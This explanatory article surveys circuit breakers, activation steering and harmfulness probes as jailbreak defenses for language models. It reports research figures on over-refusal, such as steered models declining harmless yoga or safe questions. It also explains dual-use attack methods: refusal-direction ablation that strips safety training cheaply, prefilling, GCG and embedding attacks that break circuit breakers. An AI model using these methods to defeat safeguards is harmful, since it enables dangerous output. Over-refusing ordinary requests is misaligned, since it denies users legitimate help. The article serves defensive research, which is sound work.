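# Circuit breakers and activation steering as defenses against jailbreaks of language models

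## How activation steering makes a running model refuse

Circuit breakers and activation steering are two defenses against jailbreaks of large language models. A jailbreak is an input, or some other manipulation, that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Both defenses act on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output, whereas many other defenses filter the text itself. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in June 2024, use a training method called Representation Rerouting to permanently alter the model's weights so that the internal states behind harmful text turn into useless ones. Activation steering changes the internal states while the model runs, without altering the weights.

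### Tokens, activations and attackers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network processes the result, and the layer adds what it has computed to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

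An activation, or representation, is the vector at a given layer for a given token. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses models including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Activations vary with the prompt, while the weights, which determine what each layer computes, stay fixed after training.

Developers give chat models extra training so that they help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. The models mostly decline harmful requests that are stated plainly. Jailbreaks get around this training, for example by wrapping the request in a story or by adding a string of near-gibberish that a computer search has found to work. In tests described in the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts.

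The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains harmful output. Lower is safer. The ASR depends on the judge of the output, normally a program, and a judge that misses refusals makes an attack look more successful than it is. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic judges with human labels on 50 answers. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognised only 36% of the refusals, while a dedicated safety model recognised 84%.

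The attacker's access also matters. Someone using a chatbot through a website can only send text and read the replies. Someone who has downloaded an open model has its weights, and can inspect every activation, compute how each one affects the output, and edit the model. Security researchers call the first a black-box attacker and the second a white-box attacker. These terms also appear in the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*.

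### Computing and adding the refusal direction

The standard recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. Then they averaged over each set and subtracted:

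r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Because the model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, r points from "about to comply" towards "about to refuse". Other groups instead sort the prompts by whether the model refused or complied. Each layer and token position yields a candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues tested all the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind. They chose as the refusal direction the candidate that best switched refusal on and off while otherwise changing the model least.

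Steering adds it back in while the model runs:

h′ = h + λr

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and λ is a number that sets the steering strength. The program running the model does this addition at every token, and the later layers process h′ as they would have processed h.

For example, in two dimensions, let h = (3, 4), r = (1, 0) and λ = 2. Then h′ = (5, 4), so the activation has moved two units along the refusal direction and its other coordinate is unchanged.

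How different is the new state from the old one? The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they are opposed. For h and h′, the dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 4 = 31 and the lengths are 5 and about 6.4, so the similarity is about 0.97. A larger λ moves the state further. With λ = 10, the result is (13, 4) and the similarity falls to about 0.81. But in this example the similarity stays above 0.6, the similarity between h and r, however large λ is. Representation Rerouting, by contrast, trains harmful activations towards a similarity of zero with their originals.

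In a real model λ needs tuning by hand. Too little has no effect, and too much makes the text incoherent.

The reverse operation is directional ablation, which deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the refusal direction:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. In the example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues added r at a single layer, but they ablated it at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write it back.

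"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing a single vector from each model's activations made it comply with harmful instructions it had refused. Adding the vector made it refuse harmless ones. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B declined, saying the poses could strain the body. One vector per model was enough to increase or reduce refusal, a much simpler mechanism than one might have expected from safety training.

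This is a problem for the safety of open models, because the same ablation can be made permanent by editing the weights. Arditi and colleagues estimate that jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model this way costs less than $5. Steering can protect a model only while the defender is running it, because the addition happens in the software that runs the model, and anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out.

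Within that limit, there is good reason to think steering should work. Arditi and colleagues studied how one adversarial suffix, a near-gibberish string, affected activations in a small Qwen model. Harmful requests normally produced activations with a strong component along the refusal direction r. Adding the suffix shrank that component until the activations resembled those of harmless requests. If jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal signal, a defender can restore it. This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single suffix tested on one model.

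### How much of refusal one direction captures

Models refuse for many reasons besides safety. A request may be incomplete or ask for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly distinct. On Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal.

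Yet the choice among these directions made little difference to how often the steered model refused. With every direction, stronger steering raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice did affect the style of the refusals. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human, and one taken from incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion.

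Ablation had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals but left roughly 30 to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in two other models. A single direction reliably controlled refusals that came from safety training, but even five directions at once did not capture refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything. The single-direction account therefore looks wrong for refusal in general but roughly right for the safety refusals that a jailbreak defense needs.

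How a model represents refusal may depend on how developers trained it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* argues that training on refusals with varied opening words can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken ablation attacks. In a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, refusal also depends partly on the written reasoning. Yang and colleagues had far less success steering one such model into compliance when they held its original reasoning fixed than when they let it write new reasoning under steering.

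Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied how an added vector produces a refusal by tracing its effect through the attention step, which has two parts. The attention scores, set by the QK (query-key) circuit, determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what information it takes from them. The researchers steered three models while keeping one part or the other as it was without steering. Freezing all the attention scores reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%.

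Steering mostly leaves the model attending to the same tokens but changes what information it takes from them. Although the suffix worked in part by drawing attention away from the harmful instruction, steering supplies the refusal signal apparently without needing to pull that attention back.

The finding holds for vectors added to the main activation. Some methods instead add their vector to the attention queries, where it can act only through the attention scores. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) showed in *Don't Lose Focus* that this kind of steering draws attention away from the few tokens that matter most for a task, and that the effect grows with steering strength. This helps explain why it can damage reasoning and retrieval.

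### Steering harmful prompts and sparing the rest

The term λr in h′ = h + λr is the same for every prompt, so a question about yoga gets the same push towards refusal as a question about bombs. This leads to over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a refusal vector for every prompt cut the share of safe questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 92.4% to 4.0%. Joad and colleagues got much the same trade-off from all 11 of their refusal directions, so a better direction is unlikely to solve the problem, and the steering has to depend on the prompt instead.

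Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, puts a switch in front of the addition. It uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which marks whether a prompt looks harmful. To find c they collected 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts across 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction, and took the direction along which the activations of the combined set varied most. When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. With h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. The rule is then

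h′ = h + λr if the similarity passes a threshold θ, and h′ = h otherwise.

A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. Steering may switch on when the similarity is above the threshold or when it is below, because layers differ in how they represent the condition. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best setting checked layer 7 and switched steering on when the similarity fell below 0.048.

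In the official code, as *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes it, the switch checks for harm only while the model processes the prompt, and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) notes that steering, once triggered, stays on for the whole answer. A jailbreak that looks innocent during the check is therefore not steered against, however the answer develops. The switch can also trigger on harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues found that models under CAST failed every maths problem in their tests, and they attribute this to the switch classing the problems as harmful. Later methods make steering less all-or-nothing. AdaSteer, for example, adjusts the strength to the prompt, according to the survey in *ALTSTEER* (2026).

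AlphaSteer, from Sheng and colleagues, does away with the switch. It replaces the fixed vector r with one computed from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

where Δ is a matrix learned in advance. The idea is to choose Δ so that Δh is close to r when the prompt is harmful and close to zero when it is not. The second requirement is the null-space condition:

ΔH_b = 0

H_b is a table whose columns are the activations of many harmless prompts. Multiplying any of these activations by Δ must give zero, so that steering adds nothing to them. This requires every row of Δ to be orthogonal to every column of H_b. The vectors with that property form the null space of H_b (strictly, its left null space). Sheng and colleagues first compute this space and restrict the rows of Δ to it. They then fit Δ by regularized least squares, within that restriction, so that it maps the activations of known harmful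 prompts as close to r as possible.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose all harmless activations lie along the second axis, like (0, 2) or (0, 5), and a harmful prompt gives (3, 4). Let Δ divide the first coordinate by three and set the second to zero. Then Δ sends (3, 4) to (1, 0), which is r, and every harmless activation to (0, 0).

The activations of thousands of real harmless prompts will vary at least slightly in almost every dimension, so there is little or no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the dimensions with the least variation as if they had none, and a harmless prompt gets a small push instead of no push. In the example, a harmless activation of (0.3, 5) would move by a tenth of r.

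The condition covers only harmless prompts that resemble the sample. For harmful prompts, Δ is only fitted to known examples, and nothing guarantees that the fit extends to a new kind of attack. If a jailbreak could bring its activation to (0, 4), Δ would send that to zero as well, and the model would answer as if it had no defense.

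## How Representation Rerouting trains harmful states away

AlphaSteer makes the push towards refusal depend on the prompt, but the software running the model still has to add that push. Representation Rerouting (RR) instead trains this dependence into the weights, so that harmful text produces activations unlike the original model's, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before.

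### Two copies of one model

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start with two copies of a chat model. One stays frozen and supplies the original activations, while the other has small trainable additions called adapters. During training, both copies process the same prewritten text without generating any of their own, and the training procedure compares their activations at chosen layers.

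The adapters come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Some of the weight matrices in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers each. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and k columns, and A has k rows and 4,096 columns. With k = 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. However, BA can change the layer's output along at most k directions. Zou and colleagues chose adapters over direct changes to the weights because training was more stable and the model kept more of its ordinary behavior. After training, the developer can add BA into W permanently, so the finished model is no larger or slower than the original.

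### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. RR has two, one for each kind of text. At every step the procedure draws some harmful examples from the circuit breaker set and some examples from the retain set, on which the activations should stay as they were. With h for the frozen copy's activation and h′ for the trainable copy's, the losses are

rerouting loss (harmful text): L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

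retain loss (retained text): L_r = |h − h′|

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Take a harmful state that was originally (3, 4):

| New state h′ | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the last row, (−3, −4), would score −1, and training would keep pushing the state towards it. That would be a poor result, because a later layer could recover the original state by flipping the sign. The ReLU stops this push once the new state is at a right angle to the original. The new state's length doesn't affect the score, so (40, −30) is as good as (4, −3).

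Length does matter for the retain loss, which is the straight-line (L2) distance. If a harmless state moves from (0, 5) to (0.3, 5.4), the loss is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change with the step number t out of a total of T steps:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, where c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues set α = 10 and T = 150. The rerouting loss starts with almost all the weight. At step 75 the weights are 7.5 for rerouting and 2.5 for retaining, and at step 150 they are 5 and 5. This order makes sense because the two copies of the model are identical at the start, so the retain loss has no damage to limit yet. Even at equal weights, the two losses can affect training unequally, because only the rerouting loss has an upper limit, which is 1.

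Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, put adapters on all the weight matrices in layers 0 to 20, and used batches of 16 examples. Training took only about 20 minutes on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. They trained a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, in the same way but with α = 5.

### What goes into the training text

Zou and colleagues built the circuit breaker set by having an uncensored language model write short harmful requests, with answers, across many categories. They dropped every example that closely resembled a request in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection, plus XSTest, a set of prompts for identifying models that refuse too readily.

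Llama-3 needed additional training text because it already refuses most harmful requests. When it processes a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the request may put it into a refusing state. The activations on the answer may then differ from those in a successful jailbreak, in which case training would reroute the wrong states. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests, so that the model processes them as if its refusal had already failed. Adding these answers lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

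The retain set for Llama-3 also includes examples of refusals. The rerouting loss covers the user's text as well as the assistant's, so training on harmful requests could easily disturb the states in which a normal refusal begins. The refusal examples keep those states from changing. A version trained without them was more robust, with an average ASR of only 0.6%, but it lost some general ability.

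How well the training protects against other kinds of harm depends on the harmful examples used. Zou and colleagues trained a separate Llama-3 model on each of six categories of harm, and each model resisted attacks in its own category well. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities gave more protection against the other categories than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. RR may not need examples of every attack, but its training data does need to cover a reasonable range of harmful content.

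### From a random target to no target

RR grew out of a method for unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. RMU also compares a frozen and a trainable copy, and its retain loss is the square of the one in RR. The loss on hazardous text is different:

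L_forget = |h′ − cu|²

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and the number c sets the target's length. If cu = (10, 0), training pushes every hazardous state towards (10, 0), wherever it started. Li and colleagues found that oversized activations in early layers are hard for later layers to process.

RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although the model also lost harmless introductory knowledge about viruses and computer security. RMU is still a standard baseline for unlearning, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that, on two models, removes more of the hazardous knowledge and keeps slightly more general knowledge than RMU.

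Zou and colleagues tried replacing their loss with several others that used random targets. They measured the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks, and measured general ability with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10.

| Rerouting loss | Llama-3: ASR | Llama-3: MT-Bench | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (RR) | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |
| RMU | did not converge | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |

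On Llama-3, training with the RMU loss did not converge. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely reason. In its tests on Zephyr-7B, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but failed at layers 11 to 31. Activations grow longer in deeper layers, and where they were already longer than c, training left their length unchanged and the loss did not converge. RR acts at layers 10 and 20, so a fixed c could cause the same problem there. The cosine loss avoids this problem because it ignores length.

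This cannot be the whole explanation, because the RMU loss converged on Mistral, where it gave a lower ASR than RR but reduced general ability somewhat. Another variant, which drew a new random target at every step, was less robust than RR on Llama-3 (9.7% ASR) and slightly more robust on Mistral (6.1%). The ablations therefore support the cosine loss for its stable training and preserved ability, but they do not show that it always gives the strongest defense.

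### What a right angle guarantees

A rerouting loss of zero means that, on the training text and at the chosen layers, the new state has no component along the old one. This is a broader change than directional ablation, which removes only the refusal component. For example, ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), which still has a similarity of 0.8 to the original. RR drives the similarity of the entire state to zero, and that state encodes the topic, the grammar and the thread of the sentence as well as whatever makes the text harmful.

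But a new state orthogonal to the old one can still hold the same information. Suppose training turned every harmful state clockwise by a right angle. Then (3, 4) would become (4, −3), and a second harmful state, (4, 3), would become (3, −4). Both would have a loss of zero. Yet the similarity between the two would still be 0.96, and the rotation would preserve everything that distinguished them. A later layer trained on rotated states could process them as before.

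The layers after layer 20 have no adapters, so RR training does not change them. They receive states unlike those in their original training, which is probably why the output so often turns incoherent. Nothing in the loss favors a refusal over nonsense. Zou and colleagues describe a common scenario in which the attacked model begins a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless text before revealing anything useful.

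Dang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this explanation for RMU. If a middle layer's state is close to a random vector, the model's scores for possible next tokens become partly random too, and no token stands out. They tested this on 3,260 questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity and found that the highest token score was typically lower in the RMU model than in the original, a sign of lower confidence. The result applies to RR only by analogy, because RR does not send states to one random vector.

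Incoherent output makes safety harder to measure. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports that HarmBench's automatic judge tends to class an answer as harmful because of its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense, which makes RR look weaker than it is. A test that counts only harmful answers can also make a defense look stronger than it is, because a model that can no longer write coherently will pass. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes defenses in early layers that reached an ASR of 0% while producing garbled output, which a search for refusal phrases does not detect.

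Simko and colleagues also showed that the RR loss is a special case of a contrastive loss, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. RR moves each harmful state away from its own original position, but it has no term that keeps the new harmful states away from harmless ones, and none that gathers them in one place. Their own loss adds both terms.

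They then measured how well the rerouting carries over to altered text. They took 159 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, randomly capitalized the letters or translated the text into five languages, and calculated the ratio of how far the defense moved the activations for the altered version to how far it moved them for the plain one. For the worst variant of each behavior, measured by cosine, the ratio averaged 0.49 with RR, or about half the displacement of the plain text, and 0.70 with the best version of their own method.

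*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepBend, a method that addresses the scattering of harmful states. It turns the vector differences used in activation steering into a training loss. Like RR, RepBend pushes harmful states away from their old positions, but it also makes them more similar to one another, with the aim of settling them in a single refusal-like direction. The pushing term measures straight-line distance, which can grow without limit, so the training needs careful stopping rules, as Simko and colleagues note. In RR, the ReLU stops the pushing.

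### What happens inside the trained model

To check for the rerouting, Zou and colleagues compared the activations of the original and the trained Llama-3 token by token. They gave both models the start of a harmful answer, such as the opening of instructions for making a bomb. At layer 5, before the first layer that the loss acts on, the activations differed little. From layer 10 onward, the cosine similarity between them dropped sharply. The trained model's activations were often much longer as well, although no part of the loss acts on their length.

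The change began while the model was still reading the supplied words, although Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as interrupting a model once it starts to produce harmful output. On Mistral, the change came later when they disguised a key word with hyphens. In that case the cosines fell only slightly, and the norms of the later layers' activations grew much larger once the model began writing. Three prompts and two models are enough to confirm that rerouting happens, but not to show when it usually starts.

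Apart from timing, RR differs from steering in that it does not push activations in a direction someone chose. The algorithm contains no "predefined refusal states", although the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes it as sending harmful activations to them. Zou and colleagues mention a refusal direction as a possible target but leave it to future work.

The change RR makes varies in size and direction with the input, unlike the fixed λr of basic steering, so the model needs no separate switch like the one in conditional steering. However, RR is harder to adjust because changing its strength requires retraining, whereas an operator can quickly lower λ if a steered model refuses too much.

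RR builds the defense into the model's weights and adds nothing at run time, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the defense. They cannot avoid it by leaving out a step, as they can with steering. They would have to edit or retrain the model, or find a copy of the original model.

### Reading the activations instead of changing them

If harmful text produces recognizable activations, a defender could monitor for them without changing them. Zou and colleagues tested this with harmfulness probes, small classifiers that use the model's activations at one layer to estimate whether the text is harmful. The probe checks every token of the answer, and if it flags one, the system stops generating and shows a refusal message.

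They trained the probes on the same harmful and retained text as RR. One type was linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold. The other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw more complicated boundaries. For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that the probes stopped harmless conversations about as often as RR disrupted them. The figures below are average ASRs over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack.

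| Defense | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training only | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| MLP probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| RR | 3.1% | 11.2% |

RR protected better on average, but the probes gave most of the same protection without changing the model. On Mistral, the MLP probe beat RR against two attacks, handwritten jailbreaks and direct optimization of the input vectors. A probe also lets the system give the user a clear message where RR may produce gibberish. The two can work together, and Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has tripped, so that the system can stop and explain why.

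Later work gives a reason why probes might catch jailbreaks that get past refusal. According to *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent a request's harmfulness and the decision to refuse it along different directions. A jailbreak can therefore suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal readable, and Zhao and colleagues used that signal as a guard.

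The probes have one advantage in the table's comparison, because the attackers did not know about them and never optimized against them, whereas the strongest attacks on RR worked directly on the defended model. An attacker with access to the probe could search for inputs that draw out a harmful answer while keeping the probe's score below the threshold. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily, so the 6.8% on Llama-3 is weak evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker who knows what to avoid.

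## Does the defense hold against attacks it has not seen?

Zou and colleagues make a stronger claim for circuit breakers than for probes. They call the method "attack-agnostic", meaning that it should work against any jailbreak, including ones nobody has invented yet. The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which developers run known attacks on a model and train it to refuse anyway. This tends to protect best against the attacks used in training. RR instead trains on harmful text that contains no attacks.

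### The argument in four premises

Zou and colleagues don't set their case out formally, but it comes down to this:

1. A model can write harmful text only by passing through harmful internal states.
2. Those states are the same whichever attack brings them about.
3. A sample of harmful text is enough to cover them.
4. A rerouted state cannot produce harmful text.

If all of this holds, the defender doesn't have to anticipate attacks. There are endless ways to ask for bomb-making instructions, but the instructions are much alike, so covering the outputs is enough. Zou and colleagues add that a model generates a harmful answer in many steps, and the attacker has to keep control through all of them, which gives the defense many chances to interrupt.

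The first premise is close to true by definition, but the other three need testing. A model computes every token from its activations, so they must differ in some way between instructions for a bomb and a recipe for bread. However, the first premise does not cover harm that is spread across several answers. Someone could split a dangerous project into questions that are harmless one at a time, and none of the model's activations would need to look harmful. Zou and colleagues restrict their claim to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce.

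### Results on HarmBench

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench with plain requests and nine attacks. Six of the attacks change the wording of the prompt: handwritten jailbreaks, translation into six languages, three automated methods for producing persuasive prompts (AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR), and GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a near-gibberish suffix. Prefilling supplies the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The input embedding attack optimizes the input vectors instead of choosing words, and the RepE attack steers the model away from refusal while it runs.

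The table gives the ASR for each. The adversarially trained Mistral is a model called R2D2, which had GCG attacks in its training.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
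| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embedding | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| RepE | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

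R2D2 did better than RR against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but PAIR and TAP-T succeeded against it most of the time. RR had no such gap. Its results against prefilling are the best evidence for the argument that it acts on the harmful answer and not on the request. Prefilling takes the model past the point where it would normally refuse. Both original models then nearly always continued with the harmful answer, but with RR they rarely did.

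These attacks were new to the models but not entirely new to the researchers, who chose the training settings using a fixed set of attack prompts from HarmBench's validation data. The attacks were also standard ones, and none was an adaptive attack tuned against circuit breakers.

Zou and colleagues also applied RR to a model that reads images and to one that calls software tools. On 133 harmful requests with images, an attack that subtly alters the pixels succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% with RR. When a prompt told the original model to avoid harmful answers, the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time. On 100 harmful requests to a tool-using model, forcing the answer to begin with a tool call worked 82% of the time before RR and 14% after. In both cases the researchers added harmful examples of the new kind to the training set. The results show that RR can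 extend to images and tool calls given suitable data, but they don't show whether training on text alone would have been enough.

In text too, the single-category models were best protected against harms close to their training data, though the effect was weaker on Mistral than on Llama-3. So with an attack-agnostic defense, the defender still has to decide in advance what kinds of output to prevent.

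### Cygnet

Several of the circuit-breaker researchers work at Gray Swan AI, which built a more heavily defended model called Cygnet. Cygnet is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. In the same HarmBench tests, plain requests and every attack except the embedding attack succeeded 0.0% of the time, while the embedding attack succeeded 7.9% of the time.

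Zou and colleagues describe this as roughly a hundredfold reduction in harmful output, but the average attack success rate fell about 48-fold, from 38.1% to 0.8%. For the embedding attack alone, it fell about tenfold, from 80.4% to 7.9%.

Cygnet's scores reflect RR combined with other training methods that Zou and colleagues do not specify, so there is no way to tell how much RR contributed. The other training changed the model a good deal. Cygnet averaged 71.9 on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, against 68.8 for the original Llama-3 and 68.3 for the version with RR alone.

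According to a forum comment from July 2024, someone also jailbroke Cygnet in three hours. The comment links to a social media post but does not describe the method or the output. This second-hand report is weak evidence, but it fits with the general experience that people find jailbreaks that fixed tests miss. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, a company page with entries up to March 2026, still calls circuit breakers "the first adversarially robust alignment technique" and does not mention Cygnet.

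### Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack

The embedding attack is much stronger than any search over words. A text attack on Llama-3 must pick one of about 128,000 tokens at each position. An embedding attack can adjust all 4,096 numbers in the vector at that position, even if the result matches no real token. Because the numbers vary continuously, the attacker can follow the gradient directly towards a harmful answer.

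Zou and colleagues called this attack unrealistically strong and treated its success rates (15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3) as evidence about the worst case. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these rates suspicious. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can adjust continuous inputs without limit should succeed every time, so a much lower rate may mean that the attack was badly set up.

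They took the released models and the original evaluation code and made three changes. One was to the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the vectors at each step. The original attack was very sensitive to the step size, so they switched to a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient component. They also replaced the attack's starting point, a row of identical letters, with a meaningful sentence. With the letters, a model that had produced the desired opening words would often go on to repeat the letter instead of answering. The first sentence they tried solved this.

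Finally, they changed how they counted success. They generated a response after every five steps of the attack, 20 for each request, and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, counting any success in 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

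The first two changes require no extra compute and account for around half of the rise. The original test therefore substantially underestimated the strength of embedding attacks, even under the original way of counting.

The rest comes from repeated tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defense stops 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 98.8% chance of succeeding at least once.

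The real tries were not independent, because the 20 responses came from successive stages of one attack on one request. Requests also differ in difficulty. If an attack always worked on a fifth of the requests and never on the others, the ASR would stay at 20% however many times the attacker tried. The 100% ASR therefore means that the attack succeeded at least once on every request in the test, which repeated tries alone would not guarantee.

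For dangerous information, I think most people would consider it fair to count an attack as successful if any one of 20 answers works, since the attacker needs only one good answer and can read all 20 quickly.

Errors by the automatic judge don't explain the result either. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the generated responses and found one that the judge had wrongly classed as harmful, though other responses to the same request were harmful. They also read 20 responses that the judge had classed as safe and found three that were harmful.

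One good reply on behalf of circuit breakers is that models without them did no better. Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate on three such models with the same procedure, and they stress that the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. Because every model failed, the test can refute a claim of robustness but cannot show which model is safer.

The other reply is that the attacker needs the model's weights, so the attack does not directly threaten a closed model. This reply is weak for open models, because anyone can download the weights and run the attack.

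### Later embedding-space tests

Later work confirms the weakness but makes its size less certain. Simko and colleagues ran embedding attacks on the released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model with six settings, and the attack success rate ranged from 27% to 54% by HarmBench's judge. When they took the most harmful of the six results for each request, the attack succeeded on 37 of 41 requests (90%).

A second judge, StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful an answer is, counted only 12 of the 41 as successes (29%), compared with 37 on the original Llama-3. The two judges' counts probably differ because HarmBench's judge gives weight to an answer's opening words. By StrongREJECT's stricter measure, circuit breakers still prevented most of the harm in this test.

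Easley and Farquhar (2025) found in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that unrestricted embedding attacks almost always beat every method they tested, including their own. To get a useful comparison, they had to weaken the attack by ignoring very small gradient components, which prevented fine adjustments. The weakened attack still succeeded 93.7% of the time against circuit breakers on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 95.3% on the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 8B, circuit breakers lowered the success rate from 93.8% to 65.6%.

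Nonsensical answers probably did not inflate these figures, because the judge had a separate category for them. But Easley and Farquhar trained the circuit-breaker models themselves, as a baseline for a competing method, and the original researchers might have tuned them better. Their own method held the same attack to 49.2% on Gemma and 28.1% on Llama, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

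### Attacks that use only text

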